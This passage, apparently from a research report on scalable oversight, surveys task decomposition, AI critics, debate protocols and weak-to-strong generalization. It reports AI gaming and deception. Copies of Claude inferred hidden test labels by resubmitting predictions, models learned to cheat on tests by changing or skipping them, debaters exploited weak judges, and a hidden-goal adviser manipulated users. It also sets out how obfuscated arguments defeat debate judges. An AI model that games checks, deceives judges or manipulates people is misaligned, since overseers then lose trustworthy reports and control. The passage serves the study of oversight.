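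The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but some weren't. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that overlong or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong. Discarding these answers reduced the number of steps that went wrong repeatedly.

The experiment shows that decomposition can make AI systems extremely reliable at following instructions. It provides little evidence about whether people can supervise work they don't know how to do, because the researchers supplied the strategy and knew the right answer to every step. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such simple steps, or would cost too much to split.

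| Experiment | How the work was divided | Known right answer for each step? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems, 2018 | By a hand-written program | Yes |
| Arguments about film reviews, 2020 | Into separate claims | For the main claim |
| Book summaries, 2021 | By length of text | No, people judged quality |
| Competition mathematics, 2023 | Into lines of working | For the final answer only |
| Towers of Hanoi, 2025 | Into single moves | Yes |

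### Checking 10,000 steps

Suppose an AI system's analysis of the tram networks has 10,000 steps, and one faulty step makes it recommend the wrong network. A reviewer who checks 500 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of checking the faulty one, and would have to check 9,500 to have a 95 percent chance. Like the audits of researchers' understanding described earlier, random checks are much better at detecting a widespread problem than a single fault.

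According to the earlier calculation for spot checks, a penalty of more than 19 times the gain from cheating could still discourage it during training, as long as the reviewer recognises the faulty step when they read it.

Checking every step takes a long time and produces many false alarms. If reviewers spend five minutes on each of 10,000 steps, they will need more than 800 hours. If only one step is faulty and they wrongly object to 1 percent of the sound ones, they will raise about 100 false alarms. Even if they also catch the real fault, only about one alarm in 101 will be genuine. An expert who spends half an hour on each alarm would need about 50 more hours to check them all.

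A second reviewer with the same false-alarm rate would cut the false alarms to about one if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But if both object to anything unfamiliar, they will raise mostly the same false alarms. Training on unconfirmed alarms would also be risky, because developers would penalise about 100 sound steps for every faulty one, and the system might mainly learn to avoid steps that look odd.

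### Faults between the parts

Both kinds of audit rely on the fault being in a single step, so they can miss conflicts between steps. Suppose the chapter on costs is based on the trams stopping at midnight, while the chapter on benefits includes passengers who travel at two in the morning. Each chapter is correct on its own assumption, and a reviewer who sees only one will approve it. A report with 100 sections has 4,950 pairs of sections that might conflict and 161,700 groups of three, so checking every combination would take far longer than checking each section.

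Wu and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. A man asks the heroine for her hand, and the surrounding chapter makes clear he wants a dance. The model was given only the short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also note that a novel may convey growing love or resentment through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme can be missing from the book summary even if every chapter summary is good.

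Authors can reduce the problem by listing the assumptions behind each part, so that someone can compare the lists. This would catch the conflict over night trams if both authors thought to write down the hours of service. Checking the steps is enough in a formal proof, but most other work can be flawed even when each part is sound. A report, for example, can mislead readers by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true.

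Christiano and colleagues note that a model may learn to consider a problem as a whole, even though people split the problem into parts to train it. Its answers could then be better than those of the method used to train it. But training still rewards the model for matching that method's verdict, so it does not particularly encourage the model to correct faults that the method fails to detect.

Meyerson and colleagues hope that tiny steps will also make AI safer, since an agent with a narrow task is easier to restrict and audit, and has less opportunity to conspire with others. This is plausible for deliberate sabotage but less reassuring for accidents like the invented one in which an agent moved customer records into a temporary folder and later scheduled a job to empty it. An agent that had seen only the last step would have been even less likely to notice that the job would delete the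 records.

### Parts that remain hard to judge

Some of the smaller questions are as hard as the original one. The tram report might depend on how many drivers would give up their cars, and experts could disagree about that even after reading everything relevant. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem for safety research, where someone has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true. They also doubt that existing methods can correctly combine related pieces of evidence.

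Breaking work into parts can remove the barrier of time when the work is too long for one person to check. A thousand people can each read part of a long report, and AI models can replace most of those people. This works best when each part has a clear answer and there is a sound rule for combining the answers.

Breaking work into parts doesn't by itself let people check it if they lack the concepts it depends on. Suppose a thousand people from the tenth century divide up the blueprint for an air conditioner. One can confirm that a pipe joins two boxes, and another that the drawing shows a fan. But none of them knows that compressing a gas heats it, and dividing the blueprint further won't teach them that. With time for experiments, some of them could discover it and tell the others. Science advances through many people's small contributions, so a large enough team might in theory work out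 any idea that humans can understand.

But scientists also spend years learning what others have discovered. A person with an hour to answer one narrow question can use a fact that fits into a short message, but may not be able to learn a whole subject that way. Bowkis and colleagues also consider AI systems whose arguments rely on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. If a system predicts tram use from millions of past journeys, there may be no chain of simple reasons for people to check. They could compare its earlier predictions with what happened, but that would test outcomes without splitting the reasoning into parts.

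None of these experiments tested whether decomposition can overcome a conceptual barrier. The participants already had the concepts they needed to judge film reviews, novels and competition mathematics, and the researchers knew how to solve the Towers of Hanoi. A direct test would take a problem that only specialists can judge, divide it among people with no training in the subject, and compare their verdict with the specialists'.

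## Can AI critics and debates make up for what human judges lack?

An official who can't judge a 500-page tram report can probably still check a claim that page 212 counts the same passengers twice. Finding that mistake might take days, but confirming it takes minutes. An AI critic looks for such mistakes and describes them to a person. In a debate, a second AI system answers the criticism and the person decides which system is right. With either method, the person making the final judgement may understand the work less well than the AI systems do.

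### A critic trained on planted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which critiques had found the bug because they already knew about it. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

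CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the code contained ChatGPT's mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to writing shorter reviews, then to not knowing particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs. CriticGPT therefore seems to have helped where reviewers lacked knowledge as well as time, though they could have found much of that knowledge in a manual.

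The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people looked again, and in 24 percent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison is skewed in the critic's favor, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. At that rate, people had to check about four critiques to find one serious problem.

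CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. When it wrote longer critiques, it found more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But the experiment used short pieces of code and didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted judgements would write better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may add consistent biases of their own, which could make training worse.

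By 2026, AI review had become routine at some companies, such as the one that told its engineers to double their output. AI reviewers also checked the translation of Bun, though they missed some defects. Neither case shows what share of defects AI reviewers miss.

### Testing oversight with people who know less

Researchers can measure how well a critic helps people only if someone knows the right answers. Bowman and colleagues built an experimental design called sandwiching around this requirement. Researchers choose a task that specialists can do but that neither non-specialists nor the AI system can do reliably alone. The non-specialists then do the task with the AI system but without specialist help. The researchers compare the results with the specialists' answers, change the method and try again.

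In a first experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable AI assistant about exam questions in many subjects and about long passages that they had little time to read. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. The passages created a time barrier, and many of the exam questions probably created a conceptual one, so the result is encouraging for both. But participants only had to choose between a few listed answers, which is much easier than judging a long plan.

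Sandwiching also can't show whether a method works beyond the limits of the specialists' knowledge. If refrigeration engineers had supplied the answer key in 1950, a layperson who approved the ozone-destroying refrigerants would have been marked correct, because the engineers didn't yet know about the damage.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge:

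1. Two systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, so neither gains by helping the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that claim without comparing everything about the two places. If Alice has chosen her best objection and it fails, the judge also has some evidence that her other objections would fail too.

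The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. Let *q* be the question and *H* a quick check by the judge. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob makes one reply *y*, Alice can win when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Without Bob's reply, this would be the definition of NP, with *x* as the certificate. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

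For example, suppose Alice says that there are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a trillion of them. Alice therefore has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests, so Bob can't win if Alice has told the truth from the start.

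But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he may have to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a small neural network that could recognise a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4 percent of the time. Two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal. The honest debater beat all nine possible lies for 88.9 percent of the images. This is a favourable case for debate, because neither debater could misreport a pixel.

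*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the argument in that form can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own version is short.

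### A false step that neither side can find

While testing debates between people in 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a way for the dishonest side to win. The dishonest debater makes a long argument that must contain a false step, but neither debater knows where it is. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly prove that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is impractical. In a slightly modified version of their example, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor below its square root, so she divides the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, Alice splits the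 range he picks in two and makes the same claim about each half. After 20 rounds, the chance that all his guesses were right is about one in a million. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim and rule for Alice.

Bob can offer his own proof that the number isn't prime. Alice can then reply that his proof must contain a mistake that she can't find. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see the difference in this case, because checking Bob's proof is much easier than finding the factors. But for every physics question they were studying, they built misleading arguments that were much harder to recognise.

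In their recipe, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater treats the claim as true and then adds more claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such independent claims are all true is 1 in 1,024. The argument then almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater who wrote it doesn't know where.

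A judge can't reject all long arguments, because correct ones can be long too. But someone who is 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37 percent sure that they are all correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

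### Giving each step a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, who doesn't have to find the false step. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and a person judges the last one. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's probability is, provided she gets the direction right.

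Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which one. Bob gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and says that they are almost certainly not all true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so his estimate for that claim is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about 1 percentage point.

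This creates a problem for an honest Alice, because Bob can also express small doubts about many parts of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee her a win only if she can answer every smaller question correctly and her argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. The argument is stable if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a small number.

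They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least a quarter are wrong is at most 4 percent, so *ρ* is 4. By contrast, in a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, a 1 percent chance of error in each step could add up to a 100 percent chance that the proof fails, so *ρ* is 100.

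An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters split the problem. With three splits, this is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/100,000,000 for the proof. A reward as small as the proof's would be hard to detect during training.

If Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her answer even if it is right. This is safer than approving a wrong one, but it discards good work. The guarantee is also purely theoretical. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem. A faulty definition of stability had caused the error.

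### How judges have done in practice

The first experiments with human judges had conflicting results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) discusses two that used questions about short stories. Debate didn't help in the earlier one but did in the later one, from 2023. The 2023 researchers gave three possible reasons for the difference: their debates were longer, the judges couldn't see the story at all, and the judges could question the debaters.

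Two studies in 2024 used AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues again gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped weaker judges in that study, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In the other study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text. Their result is more relevant than Khan's to an overseer who has all the documents but doesn't understand them.

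Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They had AI systems of different strengths play four games that represent oversight, and used the results to model a chain of supervisors in which each oversees a stronger system. They measured general ability on a scale like a chess rating, where a player 400 points behind is expected to score about 9 percent. With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0 percent in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. These estimates depend on the model of the chain and on how well the games represent real oversight.

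Two recent trials compared debate with advice from a single AI system. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 significantly more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. The accuracy of people who held mainstream scientific views fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent when the adviser disagreed with them.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial with 507 people and topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

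| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| People | Debate, then a weighted vote by several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |

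Debate improved people's judgements, but they still chose the wrong one of two statements 42 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transferred to related subtopics, but the difference in the third row is weak evidence for that because it could easily be due to chance. The results for AI judges were mixed, which matters because a model would have to judge most of the debates used in training.

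An experiment with a fixed debater can't show how training would change the debater. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models trained through debate gamed their rewards less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In another study, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Persuasive debaters

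Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily a debater could exploit human judges. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to add logical fallacies, jargon or length, or to exploit people's tendency to rely on what they hear first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points).

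The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect. But training also favours tricks that work. The honest side can use the same tricks, so they don't always favour a false answer. An effect of this size is about half the gain from debate that Carro and colleagues found, though the two trials used very different questions.

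AI systems may become far more persuasive than the debaters in these trials. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Debate gives a persuasive liar an equally persuasive opponent, but the judge still has to decide who is right.

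AI can also warn people about manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with an AI adviser. In half the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal. Some participants also received private warnings from a second AI system, which read the conversation but couldn't block anything. The adviser achieved its hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without this "warden" and 30.4 percent with it, even though the warden was the weaker model.

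The warden also made people suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. If losing a good decision is as bad as making a manipulated one, the warden is worthwhile only when more than about 20 percent of advisers are manipulative. If 100 of 10,000 advisers were manipulative, the warden would prevent 35 manipulated decisions but lead people to reject about 850 pieces of good advice. Some of those rejections would do little harm, because people often suggested a safer way to do the same task. Wachowiak and colleagues show that a weaker system can help people resist a stronger one, but a warden for everyday use would need far fewer false alarms.

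### Can a critic supply a missing concept?

A critic can supply a missing fact if the judge has some way to check it. Someone from the tenth century could test a critic's claim that compressing air heats it by compressing some. If an AI critic had warned the engineers of the 1930s about chlorine's reaction with ozone, chemists could have tested it in a laboratory. Debate gives a system a reason to raise such a point, because doing so can win the argument.

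Judges can also follow some arguments without understanding the concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One debater, Alice, then denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that this contradicts what Alice has already accepted, even without knowing what a functor is.

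This works because the rule for combining the statements is simple. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that much human reasoning uses complex ideas in ways nobody can reduce to rules. Barnes and Christiano similarly point out that experts often have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer but couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts may trust a concept because they have seen it work many times. A debater can report that experience, but the judge would need records of past predictions to test it.

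Critics are therefore most likely to help when an idea the judge lacks leads to a prediction that people can test, or when the judge can apply the idea mechanically. None of the trials with human judges went beyond what human experts know, because the researchers had to know the right answers to score the judges.

### When critic and author miss the same flaws

A critic may also lack the idea it needs to see a flaw, especially if it is a copy of the system that produced the work. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same network for both debaters so that neither is stronger. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. But if the model has a false belief about chemistry, both copies will miss the resulting error even when they are honest.

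Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in a report, then finds and corrects 60 of them when it checks its work. A critic with exactly the same knowledge will find none of the other 40. A critic that also catches 60% of mistakes, but independently of which ones the system catches, will find about 24 of them. If reviewers assume that the first critic is like the second, then when it finds no mistakes in a report, they will trust the report much more than they should.

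Using a different company's model as the critic may help, but models trained on much of the same text may share many errors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that AI overseers may have hidden biases or that more powerful models may exploit them. Nobody knows how many mistakes a typical critic shares with the system it reviews. Planted flaws, like those used to train CriticGPT, could help researchers measure this, but people can plant only flaws they can think of.

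## Does training on work that people can check carry over to work they cannot?

Sceptics of the risk argument can say that if training on checked work produces a system that does honest, competent work in general, nobody needs to evaluate its hardest outputs. An employer might similarly check a new accountant's first hundred invoices line by line, then stop and assume the accountant will do the rest as honestly and well. This argument doesn't rely on decomposing tasks or on a trustworthy critic, but it depends on what the system learned from the checked work.

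### Two patterns that fit the same examples

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 of a system's answers, all on questions where they can tell right from wrong. The system could earn full reward by following either of two patterns, "do the task well" or "do what reviewers approve". As with the two reporters in the diamond vault, the patterns differ only on questions where reviewers would approve a wrong answer. The training set contains no such questions, so adding even a million more that reviewers can judge correctly wouldn't distinguish the two patterns.

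Training will still favour one pattern if it is easier to learn. A model that can already do the task from pretraining may need only a little more training to apply that ability, whereas aiming at approval also requires understanding what reviewers believe. But a model that has read a vast amount of human writing probably understands that too. Any mistakes reviewers make also favour "do what reviewers approve", because that pattern fits even their mistaken judgements.

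Some people expect that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make systems good at uncheckable ones. They point out that models already write well, although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably even though it is a fuzzy task, so ordinary human feedback explains why models do it well. They don't expect that feedback to work where human judgement is systematically wrong.

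### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers can test which pattern wins by letting a small model play the part of the human reviewer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe such an experiment at OpenAI:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, making a fair number of mistakes.
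2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 questions out of 100 right, the student 84, and the large model with perfect supervision 90. The student has closed 24 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 80 percent. A student that only copied its supervisor would get 60 right and have a PGR of zero.

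The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
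| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the models were close | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra practice at predicting the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

On the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the typical PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the gap between the models was largest. The last row matters most to an overseer because the reward model in RLHF is trained to predict which replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

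They also checked whether students were learning to copy their supervisors. On the preference task, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes. But larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones, even though they were trained to reproduce them. This is some evidence that doing the task well comes more naturally to a capable model.

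An overall score can hide how often a student copies its supervisor's mistakes. The student with 84 right answers might have got right 57 of the 60 questions that the supervisor got right and 27 of the 40 that the supervisor got wrong. It would then have repeated 13 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, despite a PGR of 80 percent.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Their student models had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas future systems will be very good at predicting what people will say. The students' pretraining data also included human discussions of similar tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge, by definition, would not appear in human text.

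### From easy questions to hard ones

A small model mislabels some questions of every kind, whereas human reviewers are more often reliable on easy work and unreliable on hard work. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models only on easy questions with correct answers. They used school science, university-level science, arithmetic and trivia. Their measure resembles PGR, but its starting point is the same model without any training examples. Easy examples usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that hard ones did.

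Training on easy examples sometimes worked better, because people label them more accurately. On the science questions, training on easy data with 10 percent of the labels wrong beat training on hard data with 20 percent wrong. A developer might therefore prefer careful supervision of easy work to careless supervision of hard work.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On university questions, examples from eighth-grade science (age 13 or 14) recovered 74 percent of the possible improvement, and examples from third grade recovered 57 percent. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it anything new. They warn that the models may have seen the test questions in pretraining, and that the results may not apply to questions nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific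 ones.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to score solutions to competition mathematics problems, which were graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. They trained it on human-supervised solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 only. Using its scores to choose among a model's attempts still noticeably improved results on levels 4 and 5. In one comparison, a system trained with this reward model did better than systems trained in more ordinary ways on solutions or answers from all five levels.

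If a judge carries over this well, people could check work on easy problems and use the judge to reward work on hard ones. This is less promising in light of a later finding that reward models trained on individual solution steps do badly on mathematics harder than the standard test sets. The solvers were also weak. With a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 attempts per problem, the method reached 52.5 percent on a test that has long been too easy for leading systems.

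### What later studies found

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute these results. They used the recorded answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of every question in six sets. Their method comes from educational testing, and says that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

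1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)).

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88 percent chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of problems into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit faded at more distant levels, where the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On one set of arithmetic problems, training carried over moderately in one family of models but hardly at all in another.

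They argue that earlier studies misjudged difficulty. Questions that people find hard are often no harder than average for models, so the "easy" questions used to train a model may have included some that were hard for it. For example, the number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics set and −0.08 in another.

That is a good criticism of claims about what models can learn, but an overseer needs to know about questions that are hard for people to check. Human difficulty is therefore the relevant measure even when the model finds a question easy, which makes the results of Hase and colleagues more encouraging than Kordi and colleagues suggest. Kordi and colleagues also trained models only to imitate correct answers, so they didn't test a judge like the one Sun and colleagues built.

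Whether training carries over depends partly on the method. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), small models trained on easier planning problems improved on harder ones under every method except plain imitation. But when the researchers presented the same kind of procedure in a different form, training barely helped or made performance worse. This matters for oversight because hard tasks may differ from easy ones in kind as well as difficulty, as a safety assessment differs from a coding exercise.

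Research on weak supervisors supports the same conclusion. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that a student's success is limited by how accurate its supervisor is and how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns that too much training on weak labels teaches the student the supervisor's errors. Together these results favour small steps, with each system supervising one slightly better than itself. Burns and colleagues found that this helped in chess, but only a little with language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

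The highest PGR comes from the experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude worked on this problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, while the copies of Claude reached 0.97 within five days. When the researchers applied two of the new methods to mathematics and code, one worked on both and the other worked only on mathematics.

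Those results came from a student with about 4 billion parameters. The researchers also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew and that a better attempt might work. This test used the model closest to a leading system, and its result was the least encouraging. All the other models in these later studies are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the results provide little direct evidence about those systems.

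### When a system learns to cheat

Bad behavior can carry over too. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised AI domination in conversations unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then asked whether learning to cheat on tests would have a similar effect. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 invented examples of code that passed its tests dishonestly, by changing the tests, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. They also studied a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They compared both models with versions that didn't cheat, using three sets of questions designed to reveal deception, and concluded that learning to cheat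 causes some misaligned behaviour elsewhere.

If a test suite lets a cheat through, the system may therefore learn more than that one trick and become somewhat less honest on work that nobody checks. By the same reasoning, catching cheats on checkable work may help keep the system honest on other work, which supports the sceptics as long as reviewers catch nearly all the cheats. But researchers had to look for these particular effects, and they could recognise deception in the answers to their test questions because they had written the questions.

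What a system learns from an action also seems to depend on the instructions that come with it. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Since the code hadn't changed, the model must have been learning something from the context, perhaps whether writing such code betrayed the user. Developers can therefore write training instructions under which a shortcut they can't prevent doesn't count as dishonest. This may limit how far the misbehaviour spreads, but it doesn't remove the shortcut, and developers have to know that the shortcut exists.

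### Testing carry-over when nobody can score the target

Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure carry-over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. In their example, developers want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They train it on something they can score, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the system may become excellent at predicting their results without getting better at designing the experiment. A reliable theory of how training carries over would solve this, but researchers don't have one, so they can only test on substitute tasks.

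The most direct test is a form of sandwiching in which non-experts supervise the system's training and experts score it afterwards, using answers they have kept from everyone involved. The experts have to score the questions that fool non-experts separately, because a system that does the task well can get the same total as one that only gives answers non-experts would approve. Suppose there are 500 questions, and non-experts would approve a wrong answer to 100 of them. A system that does the task well but makes mistakes gets 80 percent right throughout, which is 80 of those 100 and 320 of the other 400. A system that always gives the answer non-experts would approve gets none of those 100 right and all of the other 400. Both systems score 400 in total.

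The answers held back for testing also have to stay hidden. Wen, Qiu and colleagues removed the correct labels from the computers that the copies of Claude could use, but let them submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. Some copies took the five examples they were least sure of, changed one prediction at a time, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. A human team also leaks the answers, though more slowly and without anyone cheating, when it tries many training methods and keeps whichever does best on the experts' questions.

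A system that makes no serious errors on 300 held-back tasks could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, which may be too high if it will do a million such tasks. Like any sandwiching experiment, the test also can't go beyond what the experts know, and training might not carry over to tasks that do. The experts may also have published their reasoning, and the model may have been trained on it.

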